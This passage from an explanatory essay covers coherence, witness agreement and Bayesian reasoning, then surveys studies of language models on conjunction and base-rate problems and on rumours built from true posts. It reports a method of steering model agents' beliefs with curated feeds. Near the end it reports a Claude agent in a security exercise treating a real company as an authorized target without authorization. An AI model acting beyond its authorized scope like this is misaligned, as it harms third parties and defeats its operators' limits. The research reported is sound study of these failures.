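| Each witness is right | One witness | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

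The middle row shows Lewis's case, in which each witness alone is weak evidence but five who agree are strong evidence. Lewis also thought we don't need to know how credible each report is, as long as it has some credibility. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, objects that we do need to know, because the less credible the reports are, the more agreement it takes to make their story probable. In the table, for example, two agreeing witnesses may leave Smith probably innocent or almost certainly guilty, depending on how accurate they are.

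Lewis's point about the number of possible false stories holds too. With 100 suspects instead of ten, two agreeing witnesses who are each right half the time make the named person's guilt 99% probable. But this assumes that a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the innocent suspects. Suppose there are ten suspects again, and Smith is the obvious one, with a criminal record and a grudge against the victim. If someone else is guilty, each witness names the culprit half the time but names Smith 40% of the time. Two witnesses who name Smith then raise the probability of Smith's guilt only from 10% to 15%. Because the story about Smith is plausible, mistaken witnesses often name Smith too, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

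### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis and BonJour disagreed about the top row of the table. Lewis held that coherence can only strengthen credibility that the reports already have. BonJour replied that the witnesses' reports need no initial credibility, because once enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right, at least on the usual definitions. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. By Bayes' theorem, the witness is then equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. If the witnesses are also independent once we know whether the claim is true, the likelihood ratio for two reports is 1 × 1, so together they also leave the probability unchanged. Huemer's proof covered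 two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different claims that fit together, such as "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal".

The result is hard to believe when there are many witnesses. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, imagines 20 independent witnesses, none with any credibility, who all pick Smith out of ten suspects. Twenty liars would be very unlikely to all pick the same innocent person. But with ten suspects, a witness with no credibility is nine times as likely to be lying as telling the truth, so it is also very unlikely that all 20 are telling the truth. The two improbabilities cancel exactly, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1.

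Part of the trouble is that "no credibility" can mean either that a witness is right no more often than chance or that the witness is as likely to lie as to tell the truth. These are the same if there are only two suspects, but with ten suspects, the second kind of witness is right five times as often as chance. According to Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roche suggested in an earlier article that BonJour had the second meaning in mind. If so, the bottom row of the table supports BonJour. Olsson considers this definition unusual and doubts that BonJour accepted it.

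Huemer later came to think that the 1997 proof did not refute coherentism, the view that mutual support can justify beliefs. He proposed that a report lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of a claim unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. Agreement between two such reports can still raise that probability. But the probability after one report is an average over the cases where the second witness does and does not confirm it. If confirmation raises the probability and its absence leaves it unchanged, the average must go up. The first report therefore had some credibility in the usual sense, which was all that Lewis required.

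Roche defends coherentism differently. Coherentists can accept that having a belief makes its truth more probable, which is all that credibility means in the theorem, and still deny that a belief can be *justified* without support from other beliefs.

### When a larger set of beliefs is more coherent

The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is no sign of truth, even for sensible believers. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but there are more of them, so by the conjunction rule they are less likely to all be true.

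Trenton Merricks replies in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995) that the probability of each belief matters, not the probability of the whole set. The twin removes the main reason to doubt that Dunnit did it, so that belief becomes more probable. Charles Cross argues in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) that BonJour's theory escapes the objection regardless, because BonJour required a system of beliefs to stay coherent over time as it takes in new observations, a much stronger requirement than coherence on one occasion.

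In 2002, Luc Bovens and Olsson found a more basic problem with the argument. The detective had evidence for the twin, but Klein and Warfield's calculation leaves it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler example. Jane says Tweety is a bird, and Carl says Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit badly together until Rick says Tweety is a penguin.

We can illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Suppose that Tweety has a 49% chance of being a bird that flies, a 49% chance of being a flightless animal that isn't a bird, a 1% chance of being a penguin and a 1% chance of being another flightless bird. Suppose also that the three people report independently, and that each is nine times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false.

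| Evidence | Tweety is a flightless bird | Tweety is a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jane and Carl | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Jane, Carl and Rick | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Klein and Warfield's argument amounts to comparing the two numbers in the top row, where the longer account is less probable. But someone who has heard all three people should compare the 0.16 from before Rick spoke with the 0.43 from afterwards. The longer account is more coherent and, because of Rick's report, also more probable than the shorter account was before he spoke.

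The conjunction rule still holds within each row. Someone who has heard only Jane and Carl might think of a penguin to reconcile their reports. This gives them the same coherent account as someone who also heard from Rick, but with a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.43.

### No measure works every time

Even with credible, independent witnesses, it doesn't follow that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable. To test that idea, philosophers first needed a way to measure coherence. Two simple measures for a pair of claims are

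$$\text{overlap} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A \text{ or } B)} \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}$$

Olsson suggests that the overlap measures how far claims agree, and that the ratio, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed, measures how striking the agreement is. If there are ten suspects and two witnesses both say "Smith did it", the overlap is 1 and the ratio is 10. If both say "Smith, Jones or Brown did it", the overlap is still 1 but the ratio is only 3.3.

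Under Lewis's definition, a set of claims is coherent if each is more probable given all the others. This turned out to be too generous. Olsson imagines a town where only students like parties, only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties. The claims that a suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds meet Lewis's definition, since anyone who likes parties must be a student, and so on. But a student who likes parties is very unlikely to be in his eighties and watch birds.

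Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no formula for coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more probable given the witnesses' reports. This holds even when all else is equal, including the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that every claim in the set is true. The proof assumes that the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, and that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence.

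Let *x* be the probability of a report if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. Reliable witnesses have a low *x*. Let *a*ᵢ be the prior probability that exactly *i* of the *n* claims are false. Each false claim requires a mistaken report, so the reports are *x*ⁱ times as probable when *i* claims are false as when none are. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{reports}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_n x^n}$$

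The two witnesses who are each right half the time fit this formula, with *a*₀ = 0.1, *a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 0.9 and *x* = 1/9. For their proof, Bovens and Hartmann use two sets of three claims:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Posterior, *x* = 0.1 | Posterior, *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

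Good witnesses seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is that one claim is false. That is more likely in the first set, so the second set is more likely to be true. Poor witnesses often make two mistakes, which makes the first set more likely to be true. Which set is more likely to be true therefore depends on the witnesses, but we assume that the coherence of the claims does not. Any coherence measure that ranks one set above the other will be wrong for either good or poor witnesses.

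Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Perhaps some pairs can't be compared, and when two sets can be, the more coherent one is more probable.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. In this model, nobody knows how good the witnesses are. Each has a probability *r* of being fully reliable, and is otherwise a guesser who makes a claim with a probability equal to its prior, *h*. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, admit that real guessers do not always behave this way but consider the assumption realistic enough to be useful. The posterior probability of the claim is

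$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

Setting *h* to 0.1 and *r* to 4/9 gives 0.9 again, because a witness who knows the answer four times in nine and otherwise guesses among ten suspects is right half the time.

For any given *r*, the posterior is close to 1 when the claim is extremely improbable beforehand, since guessers would almost never agree on it. It falls as *h* increases, reaches its lowest point at *h* = *r*/(1 + *r*), and rises again. Olsson's proof uses the fact that this lowest point moves as *r* changes. With *r* at 0.1, two witnesses who say "Smith did it" have a 33% chance of being right, and two who say "Smith, Jones or Brown did it" have a 45% chance. With *r* at 0.5, the order reverses, to 93% and 89%.

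So a measure that scores one of these agreements higher than the other will be wrong for some value of *r*. The same holds for any two claims with different priors below one half, because a suitable *r* can put the lowest point below both priors or above both. Olsson then extends the argument to higher priors, which rules out every measure except those that give all pairs of identical reports the same score. The overlap is one of these, but it can't show which agreement to trust more.

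### What "all else equal" should mean

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, point out that a defender of coherence can easily answer both proofs by saying that the two sets in a troublesome pair are equally coherent. The claim that *more* coherence means more probability then doesn't apply to them. Olsson makes the same point against Bovens and Hartmann, but thinks that this answer gives up too much in the case of identical reports, which are common in court and in daily life.

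Meijs and Douven also question what the proofs hold equal. They suggest fixing the prior probability of each claim separately, rather than the prior probability that all the claims are true. Bovens and Hartmann's example does not meet this condition, because the average probability of a claim is 0.28 in the first set and 0.42 in the second. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample that meets it, but had not proved that none exists. Schupbach (2007) agrees in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* that other plausible conditions avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result.

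Olsson would reject such conditions, because he thinks it makes sense to hold something fixed only if this doesn't limit how coherent the claims can be, and fixing their prior probabilities does. Meijs and Douven find that rule too strict, since an infinite range of coherence scores can remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the better objection that holding more and more things equal will eventually make coherence a guide to truth by definition.

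The philosopher Greg Wheeler questions the independence assumption instead. Olsson treats independent witnesses as the most favourable case for coherence, so that if coherence fails there, it fails everywhere. Wheeler argues that they are a peculiar case, and that little follows from the theorem about other ways evidence can fit together. He also suggests asking whether coherence shows that the *sources* are reliable. In Olsson's model it can. If two witnesses each have a 4/9 chance (0.44) of being fully reliable and both name Smith, that chance rises to 0.80 for each. However, Stefan Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence is a guide to reliability in every case either.

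The theorems rule out a guarantee, but most people don't need one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in Staffan Angere's computer simulations the more coherent set was usually the more probable one for almost all the established measures. The theorems also give no reason to doubt the calculation for the ten suspects.

### When one person supplies the whole story

Coherence is evidence that a story is true when its parts would probably not have fitted together if it were false. This requires that the sources be more accurate than chance, that they not influence one another, and that they could have been wrong in many different ways. Judging how strong this evidence is also requires a rough idea of how reliable the sources are.

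A story that one person works out alone seldom meets these conditions. Lewis noted that a novelist makes the parts of a novel agree, and that their agreement is no evidence that the events happened. The same goes for a theorist who adds assumptions to save a favourite idea. An attorney who thinks of a motive because it suits the case would have thought of it whether or not the defendant was guilty. The motive's fit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and, like the testimony of a witness who copies another, adds no support.

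This can happen without anyone deliberately inventing anything. According to a review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a person who "remembers" one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to "remember" others consistent with it. That weakens Lewis's defence of memory, which needs recollections to be independent. Coherence shifts cause a similar problem, because opinions that have all moved towards one verdict are not independent reasons for it. The steps in a language model's chain of thought are not independent either, since each depends on the text before it, and several copies of one model may share the same errors.

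One person can still collect independent evidence by checking parts of the story against something outside it. A detective who suspects that Dunnit has a twin can look in the register of births. The register might not list a twin, so if it does, that entry is a new report, like Rick's about the penguin. A detective who only imagines the twin can explain the conflicting testimony just as well, but has no more evidence than before.

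## Language models on textbook conjunction and base-rate problems

A language model's answer to the Linda problem is harder to interpret than a person's. The problem often appears with its solution in training data, so a model may answer correctly from memory without applying the conjunction rule, an issue researchers call contamination. A wrong answer may mean that the model treated a good story as a probable one, or that it took "probable" in the conversational sense that Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe, since it learned the word from people who use it in both the conversational and the mathematical sense.

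### Early errors

The obvious remedy is to write a new problem. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, used one that other researchers had written for models. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? They asked four models 20 times each, and none of the 80 responses was correct. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose "an artist who likes to read" every time. Gemini chose it once and declined to answer the other 19 times.

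Llama 2's explanation was that the coat and hair suggested a creative personality. GPT-4's output gave a better reason, that a woman reading in a café presumably likes to read. Suppose she has a 10% chance of being an artist, and 95% of artists who read in cafés like to read. The probability that she is an artist who likes to read is then 9.5%, so choosing this longer description over "artist" is an error of only half a percentage point. The test shows that these models did not apply the conjunction rule, but it does not show that they would greatly overestimate a story's probability.

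Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless codes, so that "artist" became "b321". The models' score rose to 27 correct answers out of 80, but the gains were erratic. GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten when the prompt added neutral descriptions to the codes (such as "a property describing their hair") and once out of ten without them. A model applying the conjunction rule would have succeeded with both prompts, because the rule does not depend on what the codes stand for.

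### Changing the names and keeping the logic

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, turned this idea into a statistical test. A model has a token bias if changing some tokens (the words and parts of words it processes) shifts its answers in a predictable direction even though the logic stays the same. Jiang and colleagues generated hundreds of new problems and gave nine models an original and an altered version of each.

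Pairs in which a model gets both versions right, or both wrong, reveal nothing about the effect of the change. The test therefore uses only the other pairs. Let *n*₁₂ be the number in which only the original is right, and *n*₂₁ the number in which only the altered version is right. A model that reasons the same way each time, with occasional random slips, should produce about as many of one as of the other. With more than ten such pairs, the test statistic is

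$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}}$$

Suppose that out of 500 pairs, a model gets only the original right in 60 and only the altered version right in 30. Then *z* = −30/√90 = −3.16, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in 1,000 tries. But the model's accuracy is only six percentage points lower on the altered versions. The test is good at detecting that wording matters, but a significant result can come from a small effect.

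The best evidence of recall came from an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who showed the models a solved example before each new problem. The models did better when the example was the Linda problem than when it was the same problem about someone called Bob. The new problem was identical in both cases, so the name "Linda" seems to have cued the right kind of answer.

Another change altered the added detail. One problem described Kai, a community leader passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and asked whether he was more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation organizations. The models did better when the second option said instead that he was learning the ukulele. People are also misled more by details that fit the description, as the violinist's umbrella showed, so this result is evidence of a human-like weakness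 but little evidence about memory.

The models also made more errors when a problem named a celebrity. In one problem, they had to choose whether it was more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour would flop, or that it would flop but she would eventually sell over a million tickets. Replacing Swift with an unknown "Lauren" improved accuracy. Jiang and colleagues treat the name as irrelevant, which it is to the conjunction rule, but it makes the longer story more believable because Swift is far more likely than Lauren to recover and sell a million tickets.

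Hints, such as naming the fallacy, helped every model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are "not yet genuine reasoners", but they apply a strict standard, under which irrelevant changes to a problem must make no difference. Most people would fail it too, since their errors on the Linda problem became rare when the question asked about 200 women. Sensitivity to wording shows that an ability is unreliable but doesn't show that it is absent.

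### Larger models and human-like errors

Models trained on human writing might become more rational as they improve, or more like humans. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies. The study gave 12 models 16 questions from the psychology of judgment and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Ten questions, including one on base-rate neglect, concerned beliefs and had correct answers. The other six concerned preferences.

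In one preference question, a person who has been given $1,000 chooses between a further $500 and an even chance of a further $1,000. In a second question, a person who has been given $2,000 chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues called an answer "human-like" if it departed from the rational answer in the way people usually do. For each model, the table counts the questions on which most answers were human-like and those on which most were rational.

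| Model | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Smaller and older models did worse on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On the preference questions, the older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models learn more about statistics from their training data, and that training on human feedback makes their preferences more like those of the people giving it.

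The researchers kept the original wording of the questions, so a larger model may simply have remembered more of the published answers. In another experiment, which is less open to this objection, they showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked for forecasts. The smaller models, like people, expected high or low values to last longer than they should, while the larger ones were more accurate. All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and several generations have since replaced them.

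*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 383 computer-generated problems to reduce the risk of contamination. The problems test logic, not probability, but the errors they invite resemble a preference for the better-fitting story. In one problem of this type, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second premise is that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is the true one. But her king fits the first alternative, and 60% of people in one experiment accepted the conclusion that Mary has an ace.

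Richardson and colleagues tested 38 language models, using a theory of human reasoning to predict the error people would make on each problem. According to the theory, people keep several alternatives in mind, then drop those that match new information less well, sometimes too early. When models had higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, a larger share of their errors tended to match the predicted ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

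The human-like share of errors can rise as models improve, even if the number of human-like errors falls. Suppose a weak model makes 200 errors, 40 of them human-like, and a strong model makes 50, 20 of them human-like. The strong model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its human-like share is 40%, compared with 20% for the weak model. This would happen if training removed careless slips faster than it removed tempting mistakes.

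Overall accuracy averaged 41% and had essentially no correlation with a model's rating, so higher-rated models did not make fewer errors overall. Richardson and colleagues also found no reliable link between a model's rating and the share of its answers that were human-like errors. They had selected problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, so the set is a poor guide to reasoning in general. Reversing the order of the premises turned many of the fallacies into correct answers, including half of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Order also affected the mock jurors, although it is irrelevant to whether a conclusion follows.

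### Using a base rate and condemning it

A model may handle base rates well in one kind of question and badly in another. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then revised it after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their revisions were in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires and close to the correct size.

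In a second experiment, each model answered a similar question about a pilot and a flight attendant, followed by unrelated trivia questions. It then read about Person X, who knew that a certain man and a certain woman had both performed surgery, and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The median human ratings were 3 to 4, but GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates in the same way.

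The models' answers to the hospital problem can be defended using their own estimates. In almost every trial, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, whatever their sex, and Person X is wrong. The base rate matters only to someone who thinks some nurses perform surgery. For example, if doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to do so, and the prior probability of being a doctor is 0.7 for the man and 0.3 for the woman, the posterior probabilities are 0.96 and 0.81.

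This defence justifies the models' low accuracy ratings better than their fairness ratings, which were the lowest possible. It is also weaker for a further test, in which Person X made the same kind of judgment about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The models condemned these judgments too, even though carving a pig does not prove that someone is a butcher. People were more lenient about these jobs than about doctors. How a model uses base rates in a numerical question therefore poorly predicts how it will treat them when a social norm is involved.

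*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on pairs of questions, one with a feature known to bias people and one without. In the family of problems that includes base rates, the biasing feature shifted answers by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. That family also includes anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number) and sunk costs, so the effect for base-rate problems alone could be large or negligible.

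### Unfamiliar problems for newer models

Models released in late 2025 and 2026 rarely break the conjunction rule on ordinary test questions. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. A companion test checked a less famous requirement, that estimates move steadily in the right direction as a quantity in the question changes. All five models violated it 28% to 33% of the time.

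The contrast is sharper for Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities without writing any reasoning. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it the original conjunction problem 500 times and a version with a different occupation and activist group 500 times. Jev was right every time on the original, but on the edited version it was always wrong and gave the correct answer a probability of less than 3%.

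Asking one question 500 times shows only that the answer to that question is stable, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of its answers, but its results varied widely by scenario. It was always right on 11 and always wrong on nine. Its accuracy was 40% when the conjunction was listed first and 52% when it was listed second. The pattern looks more like a rule that Jev applies only in some wordings than a general preference for good stories.

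In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises but only 0.59 on 20 exercises designed to mislead intuition, although the mathematics was not advanced. Chains of thought made little difference to accuracy on the standard exercises but generally improved it a good deal on the misleading ones, where ChatGPT 5.4 with a chain of thought scored highest, at 0.84.

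Avena and colleagues also tested models on disguised versions of some classic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on the disguised versions, and it fell most when they didn't use a chain of thought. The true drop may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original puzzles despite the disguise.

One puzzle had a different answer as well as a different story. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants the "golden" sheep, whose rich owner will pay to get it back. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who cannot tell the sheep apart,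 opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The sheep revealed is the ordinary one.

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary sheep. If it hides the car, the host would have shown the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". Someone who had never heard of the original puzzle would have no special reason to make that mistake, so a wrong answer can also come from memory of it.

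In a further experiment, Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each question and presented it as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when the answer stood alone, by 7% when it came with a flawed argument the researchers had written, and by 34% when it came with a wrong solution produced by another model. Chain-of-thought reasoning did not clearly protect against these drops. The wrong solutions contained mistakes that a strong model had already made, so their wording may not be the only reason they were so persuasive.

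Chains of thought may also help less on counter-intuitive questions, where models need the help most. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies, some of them counter-intuitive. A chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 in the counter-intuitive cases. A model that would otherwise be right half the time would be right 95% of the time with the larger gain and 83% with the smaller. The models' success was not explained by recall of published findings. Accuracy did not reliably depend on how often researchers had cited a finding, and the models were right only 39% of the time about one of the most famous, an experiment in which nurseries fined parents for arriving late.

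None of these experiments isolates base rates, but Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning models a new puzzle with the structure of the taxi-cab problem. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time, but the cat says that it is not. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 cases, the cat would deny that the card is next to it 18 times when it is and 9 times when it is not, so the card is probably next to the cat.

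Different models sometimes gave opposite answers. But they also had to work out from a list of coordinates which book was next to the cat, so some of the errors may have been mistakes in geometry.

### When nobody supplies the base rate

The cat puzzle, like the taxi-cab problem, states the base rate in the question. Solving it requires knowing that the number matters and doing the arithmetic. Outside a textbook, a person or a model must first notice that a base rate is relevant, choose the class of cases to count, and find or estimate the rate. A model could score 100% on problems that state the base rate and still fail at any of these steps.

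*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to real tasks by testing seven leading models on quantities they had to infer from context. It checks their answers against the law of total probability, which for the chief executive's resignation is

$$P(\text{resigns}) = P(\text{resigns} \mid \text{fraud}) \times P(\text{fraud}) + P(\text{resigns} \mid \text{no fraud}) \times P(\text{no fraud})$$

The earlier figures give 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.082 × 0.975 = 0.10. A model that gave those four numbers but put the probability of resignation at 0.3 instead of 0.10 would contradict itself. The least consistent of the seven models was about 4.5 times as inconsistent as the most consistent. Persistent inconsistency was specific to certain questions and was a sign that the answers were wrong, but it was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned.

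Asking about combinations of events makes such contradictions worse. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the inconsistency of models' stock forecasts by the profit a trader could make from them however the stocks performed. The profit rose when the questions covered two stocks together, and even when the prompt merely included information about a second stock.

These tests of probabilistic consistency need no answer key, so they are useful where nobody knows the true base rate. However, a model whose base rates are wrong but consistent with each other would pass them.

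## Unsupported rumours inferred from true posts

News on social media arrives as scattered posts that the reader has to connect, whereas a textbook problem supplies the facts the reader needs. Suppose one post puts a police officer at the scene when an attack began, and a later one reports that the officer has died. Neither post gives the order of the deaths, but it is natural to conclude that the officer was killed first.

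Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that language models often make this kind of leap. In what they call narrative overfitting, a model infers a link between true statements and then treats that link as fact. One of their examples is the officer, Ahmed Merabet, who was among the 12 people two gunmen murdered in the January 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. After reading true posts about the attack, a model accepted in all five of its attempts that Merabet was the first victim. In fact, the gunmen first killed Frédéric Boisseau, a maintenance worker, in the lobby of the magazine's building, and shot Merabet later in the street.

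A base rate would have helped. With 12 people dead and no other evidence, each had a one in 12 chance of being the first. If Merabet's early presence tripled the odds (an invented figure), the probability would rise only from 8% to 21%.

### Fourteen models and six news events

For each rumour, Hu and colleagues had a language model select true posts about the same event and arrange them into a feed that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. A second model, acting as a news analyst, read the feed without being given the rumour, then reported its account of what had happened and its confidence in that account. It then received the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it.

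The study covers 14 models and 1,090 rumours, with five attempts at each rumour. The rumours come from six events of 2014 and 2015: the Charlie Hebdo attack, a siege in a Sydney café, the unrest in Ferguson after a police shooting, a shooting in Ottawa, the Germanwings air crash and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

| Models, from smaller or older to larger or newer | Rumours accepted |
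|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 83.1%, 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7, 14 billion parameters | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

The GPT and Claude models accepted fewer rumours as they got larger or newer, while the Qwen models accepted more as they got larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, is the newest of the 14 models and accepted rumours at the lowest rate. Much stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, and these figures are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

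The feeds caused most of the acceptance. In a separate check on 158 rumours, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rated 5.8% of them true when given no posts and 57.2% when given the feeds. The latter figure stayed the same when the real names in the feeds were replaced with fictional ones and the rest of the text was left alone.

Hu and colleagues also describe the models as overconfident. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half the attempts. But that confidence was in the model's own summary of the feed, which it wrote before it saw the rumour, so it only loosely measures how sure the model was that the rumour was true.

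Asking for a chain of thought did not help. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in one small Qwen model and from 74.9% to 81.7% in a small DeepSeek model. Earlier in the year, the same group's *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported more broadly that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Two small models and one event are weak evidence for that claim, and the GPT and Claude rows of the table don't show the effect.

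### What it means to accept a rumour

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016), the source of the posts, defines a rumour as a circulating story that seems credible but is hard to verify, so a rumour can be true. Of the 330 conversations analysed, 159 were about rumours that proved true, 68 were about false ones, and 103 were about rumours that remained unsettled. Hu and colleagues used only false and unsettled rumours as targets. If their mix resembles that sample, about 60% of the targets were unsettled, and some of those may be true. The acceptance rates therefore show how often models went beyond the evidence, not how often they were wrong.

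People also went beyond the evidence. Zubiaga and colleagues report that Twitter users tended to support every unverified rumour, and became reasonably good at telling true rumours from false ones only after someone had confirmed or debunked them. The typical true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the typical false one took over 14.

The models also had to answer "true" or "false" to a question about whether the feed *supported* the rumour. A feed can support a claim without making it probable, so some of the "true" answers may have been fair replies to the question as worded. In the Ottawa example, the rumour was that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the material behind the feed mentioned reports that he had. Saying that such a feed supports the rumour is hardly an error. The Sydney example is a clearer mistake. A model took the posts' count of 13 people as the number of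 hostages, but the gunman was holding 18.

A bigger reservation is that the feeds were designed to persuade. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure, which included repeated rounds of revision, and 26.8% when a single prompt produced the feed. The high rates measure how models respond to a skilled deceiver, not how often they would make such mistakes with an ordinary feed. The mistakes are also partly excusable. When someone has picked posts to fit a story, their fit is no better evidence than the attorney's convenient motive, but the models were not warned that the posts had been picked, and the posts seemed to come from different people.

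The error can also occur without a deceiver. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent decided that a real company was one of its authorized targets because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that anyone had authorized an attack.

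The 1,090 rumours are also less varied than their number suggests. Zubiaga and colleagues sorted all the rumours about these six events, including those that proved true, into 240 stories, so many of the 1,090 must be versions of one another. The models may also have been tested on even fewer rumours. The dataset lists 126 about Putin's absence, but for ten of the 14 models the acceptance rate on that event is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if each model had been tested five times on six rumours. Acceptance rates this high would still be meaningful with a smaller sample, but small differences between models or events might not be.

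### When copies of a model agree

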